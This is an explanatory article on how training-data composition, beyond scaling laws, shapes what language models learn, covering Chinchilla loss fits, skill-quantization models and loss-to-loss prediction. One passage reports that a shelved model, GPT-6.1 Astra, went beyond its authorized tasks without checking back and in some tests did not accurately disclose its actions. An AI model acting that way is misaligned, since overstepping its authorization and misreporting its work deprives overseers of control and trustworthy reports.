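# Data quality versus scaling: how the composition of training data decides what a language model learns

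## What a scaling law predicts and what it leaves open

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by learning to predict it. Its developers collect a large body of documents, called the training data, and adjust the model until it predicts them well. The result depends on the amount of text and its composition, meaning what it contains and in what proportions. Researchers use formulas called scaling laws to forecast how a model's average prediction error depends on the amount of text before training it. Composition is harder to reduce to a formula, but it directly affects whether the model can write working code or stays within limits a user sets.

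The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token a probability p, its error at that position is −ln p, measured in nats. The error is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. The loss is the average error over all tokens, and lower is better.

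A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. After each batch of text, training shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two for the prediction and four for the correction, so training N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations. Researchers call this total computation, or compute.

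Developers usually train a language model in three stages. Pretraining uses broad text from the web, books and code. Midtraining continues on a smaller, selected body of text. Post-training then tunes the model on instructions, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for completed tasks. The scaling laws below describe the loss at the end of pretraining, before the later stages prepare the model for its users.

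### From learning curves to a formula

Researchers found power laws in deep learning before today's large language models existed. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained systems for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on successively larger portions of a dataset. In all four domains the error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data multiplied the error by the same factor. The exponent of such a curve sets how fast the error falls, and the coefficient sets how high the curve lies. Better model designs lowered the curves without making them steeper. The exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas most theory had predicted −0.5 or −1.

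Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the approach to parameters and computation, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When neither data nor computation was the bottleneck, doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Based on their curves, they recommended using most of any additional computation for a larger model and comparatively little for more text.

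Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised that recommendation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. For ten times the computation, the earlier rule prescribed a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the tokens, while the new rule multiplies both by about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite later work that traced the discrepancy to further choices of method, including how to count parameters and tune small models.

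As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who also care about the cost of running a model often train on far more data. LLaMA-3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

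### The standard formula and a worked prediction

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in the form that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for learning from a limited number of tokens in a limited number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow, and the coefficients A and B set their scale.

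The constants in the 2022 paper need a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that the paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The consequences were practical, because the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, in conflict with the 20 that the same team had chosen for Chinchilla on other grounds. The corrected fit agrees with 20:

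L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The scaling law predicts the following values, in nats, for Gopher, Chinchilla, and a hypothetical model with twice Chinchilla's parameters and tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
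| Chinchilla, both doubled | 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.064 | 0.058 | 1.940 |

Gopher has the smaller parameter penalty, but its shortage of text raises its loss by more. A loss of 1.974 corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 13.9% for the true next token. Doubling both the parameters and the training text takes four times the computation and raises that probability to about 14.4%. Most of the predicted loss is E, which scaling cannot remove. Only about 0.16 nats of Chinchilla's loss can be improved, so a larger model trained on the same text can lower the loss by at most that amount.

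These figures are extrapolations, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. They should be compared only with figures from the same fit, because the original rounded constants give 1.937 for Chinchilla instead of 1.974, a difference about as large as the gain from quadrupling the computation. *Skaling* (2026) reports a variant of the formula with smaller errors than the standard one on a shared collection of training runs, but it still predicts only the average loss.

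### One training distribution, one average

The formula has no term for the kind of text. D is the number of tokens, whether they come from legal prose or computer code. The formula works because the researchers kept the training distribution (the relative frequency of each kind of text, fact or task) constant. Hestness and colleagues shuffled each dataset before dividing it, so that small and large portions would resemble each other. Kaplan and colleagues trained on a single collection, WebText2, made from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same mix for all their scaling runs: 45% from a web collection called MassiveWeb, 30% books, 10% from a second web collection called C4, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia.

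Some of the findings carry over to other data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 alone and on code alone, and again found that as the compute budget grows, parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues kept the training data the same and tested their models on books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher than on WebText2 by a roughly constant amount, but the two improved together. Neither result predicts how a model's abilities change when a developer changes the training data. A model trained only on code could fit the same budget rule as one trained on web pages and still have very different abilities. Even the budget rule may depend somewhat on the data, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which higher-quality text favoured fewer tokens per parameter. Lourie and colleagues say that their method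 is for improving models while the data stay the same, and they expect that research on the data will need different techniques.

Averaging hides more. The overall loss is a weighted sum,

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

where each w is the share of tokens of one kind and each L is the loss on that kind. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires some particular skill, a piece of knowledge or a procedure that makes those tokens easier to predict, and that a model acquires it, so that its loss on those tokens drops from 4 nats to 2. The overall loss falls by 0.002. The doubled Chinchilla in the table gains 0.034, which could reflect seventeen such skills, or a slight improvement on common words everywhere, or any mixture of the two. The total does not distinguish between them. Going further requires an assumption about how often each skill occurs, for example that skill frequencies themselves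 follow a power law.

### Skills, dispositions and rules

A developer who knows the predicted loss still doesn't know which skills the model has learned, what it tends to do, or which rule it follows in situations unlike its training data. Comparing Gopher and Chinchilla offers some evidence on all three, because the two models were trained on nearly the same data and Chinchilla had the lower loss.

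Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two, and worse in college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Some of those four reversals may be chance, since the comparison involves only one model of each kind. The loss formula could not have predicted which subjects they would be, or the size of the average gain. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. But they also cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models with equal loss had equal capabilities across changes in size, design and tuning, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Loss is therefore a sound measure for comparing models trained on the same dataset, but a much weaker one for choosing between datasets.

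A disposition is what a model tends to do when several actions are open to it. If a model can write both an insult and a polite reply, its disposition determines which one a user receives. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The mean score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference despite Chinchilla's lower loss. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5% without worked examples in the prompt. TruthfulQA scores depend on knowledge as well as the tendency to repeat popular errors, so they measure disposition only in part. The predicted loss did not indicate that toxicity would barely change while TruthfulQA scores rose sharply.

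Several learned rules can fit a model's training data about equally well, a condition researchers call underspecification. When a sentence mentions a nurse and a patient and then uses the word "he", for example, a model might work out from the sentence whom the pronoun refers to, or it might rely on a stereotype about who works as a nurse. Both methods succeed when the stereotype is right, so only sentences that contradict it can distinguish them. Hoffmann and colleagues ran such a test on Gopher and Chinchilla. For male pronouns, Gopher was right in 76.7% of the sentences that fitted the stereotype and 59.2% of those that contradicted it. Chinchilla improved on both, to 80.0% and 62.5%, but the gap stayed at 17.5 points. For female pronouns, the gap narrowed from 9.1 points to 5.8. The remaining gaps suggest that both models still relied partly on stereotypes, although accuracy alone is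 not enough to determine how a model arrives at an answer.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. A test of skill measures whether the model can do something when it is clearly supposed to. A tester studies a disposition by leaving the choice open and recording what the model does over many trials. Identifying a rule requires first thinking of cases where the candidate rules would lead to different behavior. A good result on one kind of test doesn't reliably predict results on the others.

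A recent release decision shows why developers need to distinguish them. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. The launch announcement for its predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, had reported a 0% rate of going beyond the authorized target in a test of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task.

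The episode shows a gap between what a model can do and what its developers intend it to do, but it is not evidence about what caused the gap. In its reported remarks, OpenAI does not trace the behaviour to the pretraining text, the post-training rewards or any other step. The remarks also leave open whether the model tended to overstep limits it recognized, or had learned a rule such as "complete the task" that matched its instructions during training but departed from them in the tests.

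## Working out which skills a training set will teach

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) link average loss to particular skills using assumptions simple enough to calculate with. They start from a list of skills ordered by frequency and derive both the smooth power laws that researchers measure and an estimate of how much data a network needs to learn a particular skill. Later experiments contradict parts of the model, but it remains a useful starting point for working out which abilities a training set will produce.

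### From skill frequencies to a power law

Michaud and colleagues assume that prediction depends on separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given skill or not. They also assume that networks learn the most frequently needed skills first, and that skill frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do.

Number the skills from the most frequent to the least. A sample is one token to predict, together with the text before it. The share of samples that need the skill of rank k is

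p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to one, and α sets how steeply they fall. With α = 0.5, the tenth skill is about 32 times rarer than the first, and the hundredth is 1,000 times rarer. The many rare skills further down the list form the long tail of the training distribution.

Suppose that each sample needs exactly one skill, and that the loss on it is b if the model lacks the skill and a if the model has it. A model that knows the first n skills then has the average loss

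L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

Every sample costs at least a, and those whose skill is missing cost a further b − a. The sum in brackets is the share of such samples. For large n, the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from n onwards, divided by ζ(α+1), is a good approximation to this sum. That area is n^−α/α, which gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

The excess loss therefore falls as a power law in the number of skills learned. The model learns each skill abruptly, but a single skill lowers the average loss so little that the loss appears to fall smoothly.

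The next step is to ask what limits n. If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C skills, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. The α that describes the data is then also the parameter exponent of the scaling law. If data are the limit, let τ be the number of examples that a model needs to learn a skill. In a training set of D samples, the rarest skill it can learn satisfies D × p_n = τ, so

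n = (D / (τ ζ(α+1)))^(1/(α+1))

and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues reach the same exponent for a single pass through the data by assuming that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent. With α = 0.5, a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many skills, but a model trained on ten times the data learns only 4.6 times as many, because most of the additional text covers skills it already has.

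### A rare skill in a large training set

With α = 0.5, a training set of 10^9 samples and a threshold of 1,000 examples per skill, the formula gives n = (10^9 / (1,000 × ζ(1.5)))^(2/3). Since ζ(1.5) is about 2.61, n is about 5,300 skills. Together they cover 99% of the samples.

Now suppose a developer wants the model to learn the skill of rank 100,000. This skill accounts for about 12 of every billion samples, so the training set contains about 12 examples of it, far below the threshold. The developer can either collect 83 times as much data of the same kind or add about 990 examples of that skill.

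| | Original data | 83 times the data | 990 examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 1 billion | 83 billion | 1 billion and 990 |
| Examples of the skill of rank 100,000 | 12 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Skills learned | about 5,300 | about 100,000 | one more than originally |
| Samples that need a missing skill | 1.05% | 0.24% | 1.05% |

The targeted addition barely changes the average loss. If learning a skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on each sample that needs it, learning this one lowers the average by 0.000000024 nats, whereas the larger dataset lowers it by about 0.016. A developer who watched only the average loss would see no reason to add the examples, and could not tell afterwards whether they had worked.

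The larger dataset also teaches the roughly 95,000 skills in between, so the two options are not equivalent. But bringing all of those skills up to 1,000 examples would take only about 87 million additional samples, compared with 82 billion for scaling. Collecting these samples is difficult because it requires knowing what the 95,000 skills are and where to find examples of them, which scaling does not.

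These figures depend heavily on α. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on real language models. If the frequencies fell that slowly, a model would learn about 33,000 skills from the same billion samples, and 40% of samples would still require a skill it hadn't learned. The skill of rank 100,000 would occur about 300 times in those samples, so 3.3 times the data would be enough to learn it. Targeted examples therefore save the most data when the frequencies fall steeply.

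The example also assumes that skills are independent, so that a model can learn the skill ranked 100,000th without first learning any other. It uses the same threshold for every skill, although adding two digits and following a legal argument presumably take very different numbers of examples. Finally, it assumes that the model has spare capacity for another skill.

In the original quantization model, parameters and data each set a separate limit on the number of skills a language model learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) starts from the same list of skills but derives a joint law, in which parameters and the amount of unique text together determine that number. The benefit of a larger model then depends on how much unique text is available. The form of the joint law is a choice, since the quantization model fixes only what happens when one resource is scarce and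 the other plentiful. In a language model with little spare capacity, new examples might teach one skill at the expense of another, much as whole domains can compete for capacity.

### Testing the model on known skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested their account on an artificial problem for which they knew every skill and its frequency. The input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position identifies which of 500 subtasks applies. Each subtask is to determine whether three particular bits among the remaining 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. The network must learn from examples which three bits matter, and knowing only two of them does not help predict the answer.

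The researchers made the subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million samples. On each subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and the drops came roughly in order of frequency. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell along a power law, as the derivation predicts.

The exponents matched the theory less well. A subtask ten times rarer should have taken ten times as long to learn, but took about 6.5 times as long. As a result, the exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. The number of subtasks learned did grow with the amount of data approximately as predicted, if the researchers also counted subtasks the networks learned after training would normally have stopped.

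This experiment shows that separate skills with power-law frequencies can produce a scaling law, but it shows little more, because the researchers built the problem out of such skills. For evidence about language, they turned to Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same collection of text.

### Looking for skills in language models

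The Pythia analysis covered seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Michaud and colleagues recorded each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the curve, and they excluded it from the measurement.

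If predicting each token took a single skill, the loss on that token should drop once, at the model size where the skill appears. This happened for some tokens, but for most the loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call a token monogenic if predicting it takes one skill and polygenic if it takes many. Predicting a word in a conversation between two physicists, for instance, can require grammar, knowledge of physics and attention to what the speakers have just said.

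Polygenic tokens make it hard to apply the worked example to a real corpus. A passage that requires a rare skill also requires common ones, so there is no obvious way to count the examples of a single skill. Michaud and colleagues also raise the more basic doubt that gradual improvement on most tokens might mean models learn gradually, without any discrete skills. They add that the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

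The researchers also tried to find skills automatically. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they calculated the gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the parameter changes that would improve the prediction. Tokens with similar gradients plausibly rely on the same parts of the network, so they grouped these tokens with a clustering algorithm. When they set the number of clusters to 400, many had a recognizable theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence.

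Cluster sizes offer a rough check on skill frequencies. If the exponent α is 0.083, as measured, cluster size should fall with rank to the power −1.083. The measured power was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible. However, when they applied the method to the parity problem, where they had set the true power to −1.4, it returned about −1.1. A method with errors this large cannot distinguish α = 0.083 from α = 0.24, and the worked example shows how much depends on α. The Pythia results are consistent with a power law of skills but provide little reason to prefer it to other explanations.

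### How long a model takes to reach the rare skills

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu, Michaud and colleagues (2025) questioned the link between frequency and learning time. They trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn. The network made little progress on it until it had finished learning the common task, and then improved quickly. They named this the Domino effect.

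The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, affects when a model learns a rare task. In plain gradient descent, each change is proportional to the gradient, so a rare task contributes only small changes throughout training. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the changes. In the extreme case of this rescaling, called SignGD, every parameter moves by the same distance and the gradient determines only the direction. While the common task produces most of the gradient, it determines nearly all of these directions. Once the model has learned the common task, that task's gradient shrinks, and the rare task determines the direction of steps that are still full size.

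The Domino model simplifies this by assuming that a network learns one skill at a time and spends equally long on each. Reaching rank 100,000 instead of rank 5,300 would then take about 19 times as much training. If learning time were instead inversely proportional to a skill's frequency, it would take 83 times as much. Either way, the training set must contain enough examples of the rare skill for the model to learn it.

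A strict sequence makes sense only if each skill is much more common than the next. Under a power law this is roughly true at the top of the list, but the skills of rank 5,300 and 5,301 are almost equally frequent, so there is no reason to expect a model to learn one before starting on the other. In simulations, Liu and colleagues saw a clear Domino effect only for steep distributions and the first few skills. When they repeated the parity experiment with several settings of Adam, the best-performing settings tended to give exponents between the quantization model's predictions and the Domino model's.

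The models can also be compared using published scaling laws. The Domino model predicts equal exponents for parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. For a parameter exponent of 0.34, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is closer to the reported value than the Domino model's 0.34. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, which favours the Domino model. Re-analysing the same training runs reversed the result, so it would be unwise to choose a theory on this basis.

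Liu's team also proposed the Geometry model, which represents each skill as a direction in the space of all possible parameter values, rather than as a separate block of parameters. Training teaches a skill by moving the parameters in that direction. If there are more skills than dimensions, the directions must overlap, and progress on one skill can help or harm another. In the team's simulations, performance on some rare skills ended up worse than random guessing because learning the common skills had moved the parameters the wrong way. If real networks behave like this, the assumptions of independence and spare capacity both fail, and adding examples of one skill may change performance on others.

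The Geometry model has had one numerical success, in a simulation with 1,000 skills where the kth skill's frequency was proportional to 1/k. The parameter exponent was about 0.34, close to the value for Chinchilla. The quantization and Domino models both give an exponent of zero for those frequencies. The agreement with Chinchilla may be a coincidence, since the simulation contains no language and its skills have random directions.

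### Why skill frequencies might follow a power law

All of these models take the distribution of skills as given. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to derive it from the structure of data. The paper treats every possible input as a point on a grid and connects two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Connected points form clusters, and each cluster corresponds to one skill. If the connections are random, the sizes of the clusters follow from percolation theory, a branch of physics also used to describe how fluids spread through porous rock.

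The sizes of the clusters depend on how many neighbours share a rule. At a critical density of connections, cluster sizes follow a power law, which reproduces the ordered list of skills in the quantization model. Above this density, one enormous cluster dominates. The model then learns by approximating a single complicated function more and more closely, and adding examples would sharpen its answers in one region without teaching it a separate skill.

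Brill tested the theory on simulated regression data, and nobody knows which of the theory's cases describes language. For data with many dimensions, the theory gives α = 1 at the critical density, far above the 0.083 measured for Pythia. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Brill counts a model's effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how these relate to parameters. The theory explains how power-law frequencies could arise in very different kinds of data, but developers cannot yet use it to estimate the frequencies in a particular corpus.

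### Frequency and difficulty

In real text, common skills are often also easy, so when a model learns one early, the cause could be either its frequency or its simplicity. Which one it is matters to anyone who hopes to change the order of learning by changing the data.

Board games make it possible to separate the effects of frequency and difficulty. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself. The frequencies of the positions it encounters follow a power law, because every game begins from the same position and then branches. Early positions are the most common, but they are also the hardest to analyse because so much of the game remains. In Connect Four, AlphaZero still predicted the outcome best from the common positions, which suggests that frequency mattered more than difficulty. However,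 the loss rose smoothly as positions became rarer, without the sharp boundary between learned and unlearned skills that the quantization model implies. Neumann and Gros suggest that this is because board positions are not independent tasks.

In Oware and Checkers, many games converge on a small set of endings, so some late positions are very common even though they have little strategic importance. Beyond a certain size, larger versions of AlphaZero played these games worse. Neumann and Gros found that these versions had improved on the late positions but become worse on the early ones. The corresponding risk for language models is that a training set contains a lot of text requiring skills the developer has little use for.

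Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about the order in which language models learn skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, they tested models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks at about 20 points during training. Of these tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming the capital of a country. The other 38 combined simple operations, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when its accuracy first exceeded 80%.

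The rankings were similar across models. The mean rank correlation over 45 pairs of models was 0.81, with a range of 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Copying came first, followed by other simple operations on text, while translation and multi-step arithmetic came later. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size from the same project, even though Amber's training data was mostly natural language and Crystal's contained much more code.

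This result limits what a developer can expect from changing the mixture. Two broad collections of text can differ greatly in their proportions and still teach basic skills in much the same order. Several features of the study make the limit less strict than it appears:

- The agreement depends on how one defines learning. When the researchers instead noted when a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the mean correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. They argue that this measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being competent at the task.
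- Tasks that a model never learned counted as its last, so failures that two models shared also raised their correlation.
- A similar order does not imply similar timing. One mixture could teach every task in half the time another needs, and the rank correlation would still be perfect.
- The tasks are simple, and almost any large collection of text contains many examples of copying, plurals and capital cities. The study does not test skills like the one of rank 100,000, for which one dataset might contain ten examples and another ten thousand.

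The combined tasks can also be used to test whether skills depend on one another. If they do, a model should learn to translate a word and to capitalize it before it can do both together. Liu and colleagues found that in 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than any of its components. In 19 cases they learned it before one component, and in three before both. Skills therefore often depend on one another, although models do not always learn a task from the components researchers divide it into.

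They could also predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training, using the curves of other tasks that the model represented internally in a similar way. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This could help a developer monitor a training run, but it requires measurements from the model itself, so a developer cannot use it to find out in advance what a new dataset will teach.

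*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extended the quantization model to include a skill's difficulty and its dependence on other skills. The time needed to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of samples that need the skill and κ is its difficulty given the skills the model already has. For example, raising a number to the eighth power is hard to learn directly but easier for a network that has learned to square, because it can square three times. The 990 examples added in the worked example might therefore be more than enough if the model already has the skills the new one builds on, and far too few if it doesn't.

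In a test on 64 parity tasks of equal complexity, networks generally learned the more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. A second test used pairs of tasks in which the answer to one, the child, depended on the answer to the other, its parent. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as parent tasks, the networks learned the parents first. When the same child tasks appeared five times as often as the same parent tasks, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that did not use the parent.

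Changing only the frequencies can therefore reverse the order in which a model learns skills, at least in small artificial problems. This is consistent with Amber and Crystal learning skills in a similar order if the relative frequencies of basic skills differ less between broad collections of text than they did in the parity experiment. The reversal also suggests that if a developer adds many examples of an advanced task, the model may learn to produce the right answers without acquiring the simpler skill that the developer expected it to build on.

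### Different skills from the same data

Training starts from random parameter values determined by a number called the seed. Two runs on the same training set with different seeds usually reach a similar average loss, but they may not learn the same skills.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten seeds for each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared abruptly, but at different points in training for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

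The researchers traced the jumps to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. To continue a repeated sequence, the model has to attend to the previous occurrence and copy what came next. The researchers took the attention patterns from a version of the model saved just after the ability appeared and inserted them into the version saved just before. Inserting the patterns of 16 attention heads, the units that each compute one such pattern, was enough to recover most of the improvement. The earlier version therefore performed worse largely because its attention heads gave too little weight to the relevant tokens.

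How hard such a pattern is to find depends on more than the number of examples. In artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues varied the context length and the number of earlier positions that mattered, and found that these changes could decide whether a model solved the task completely or made no progress. A single threshold for every skill, as in the worked example, is therefore unrealistic even if two skills occur equally often.

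In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that results across seeds can split into successes and failures on tasks that included multiple-choice questions and grammatical generalization. The probability of success rises gradually as models grow, so a researcher who trains only one model at each size may see a sharp breakthrough where that probability has changed only a little. The threshold of 1,000 examples might likewise be better understood as a range over which the chance of learning a skill increases.

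This can mislead a developer who is comparing two datasets. Suppose that a small model acquires some skill in 60% of runs, whichever dataset it is trained on. If the developer trains one model on each dataset, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them will have the skill, and the difference will look like an effect of the data. Training with several seeds per dataset reduces this risk, but developers can rarely afford to do that for the largest models, as they can for small ones. The largest models may acquire the skill more reliably, but a developer usually has only one run to judge by.

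## Translating a loss figure into capabilities

A developer can forecast a model's loss on a task by using a scaling law to predict its loss on general text, then using a second formula to convert that figure into loss on the task. The second formula depends heavily on the training data and very little on the model's design. Converting task loss into the percentage of correct answers works well for some tasks and badly for others.

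### From computation to task loss

The scaling law covers the first step. The second step needs a loss for the task itself, which researchers usually get by giving the model a question and measuring its loss on only the correct answer.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, some of them mostly web pages and one entirely code. They found that a shifted power law links a model's training loss to its loss on other text or on a task:

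L_task = K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_task

E_train is the constant E from the scaling law for the training distribution. E_task is the task loss that would remain after unlimited training on that distribution. Researchers estimate both from ordinary scaling laws, then fit K and κ to the measured losses.

The corrected scaling law for Chinchilla has an E_train of 1.817 and predicts a training loss of 1.974 for the model. For a task with the invented constants K = 4, κ = 0.8 and E_task = 0.5, this would give a task loss of 1.41. Doubling both parameters and tokens would lower the training loss to 1.940 and the task loss to 1.25. If the answers are single tokens, the typical probability of the correct one would rise from 24% to 29%. A drop of 0.034 in training loss can therefore produce a larger drop in loss on a particular task.

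When the exponent κ is below 1, each further reduction in training loss lowers the task loss by more than the one before. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this pattern on most question-answering tasks, and suggest that such tasks depend on rare parts of the training distribution that models learn late. When κ is above 1, each reduction lowers the task loss by less than the one before. This happened when they trained models on web text with little code and tested them on code.

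E_task matters even more for choosing data, because it depends on the training corpus. Brandfonbrener and colleagues extended their curves to the lowest achievable training loss, and the predicted loss on a different dataset often remained well above what training on that dataset would achieve. If a corpus lacks the relevant material, scaling up can therefore reduce the loss only to a certain level, which adding the material could lower.

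A similar formula relates the losses of two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens from different datasets. It saves work when a developer has already studied one of the datasets thoroughly. With 88 models trained on the old dataset and only eight on the new one, the formula accounted for at least 98.6% of the variation in loss on the new dataset. A scaling law fitted to the eight new models alone accounted for between 45% and 97.5%.

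Predictions of task loss were less accurate. The researchers forecast the task losses of models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with about 20 times the computation of the largest models in the fit. The average error was 1.6% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and 10.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The errors were 9.2% and 24.8% when the researchers simply assumed that the new dataset would give the same task loss as the old one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that many of the failures come from poor estimates of the lowest achievable losses, which no one can observe directly.

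### What moves the curve

All of those models shared one design and training recipe, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the data from that of the model. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed these factors one at a time. They used over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and plotted each checkpoint's loss on one set of text or questions against its loss on another. Checkpoints from the same training setup form a curve. New checkpoints should fall on the same curve if a change only makes training faster or slower, but form a new one if it alters how well a model with a given loss does on a task.

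The researchers trained models with up to 420 million parameters and added public models with up to 20 billion. They compared two very different architectures. Llama is a transformer, which uses attention, and Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a compressed summary of earlier tokens. To compare models that divide text into tokens differently, they measured loss in bits per byte of text. The table gives the area between the fitted curves for the base and altered setups, over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte.

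| Factor changed | Options in the researchers' own models | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4, and a version of The Pile (a mixed collection) without copyrighted text | 0.22 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 128,000 and 50,000 tokens | 0.01 |
| Architecture | Llama and Mamba | 0.02 |
| Model size | About 59 million to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
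| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Two learning rates, two schedules and two strengths of weight decay | 0.02 |

An area of 0.22 corresponds to an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte, about ten times the gap from changing the architecture. Comparisons between the altered setups showed the same pattern, with areas of 0.17 to 0.19 whenever the data differed and at most 0.03 otherwise. Among the public models, even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

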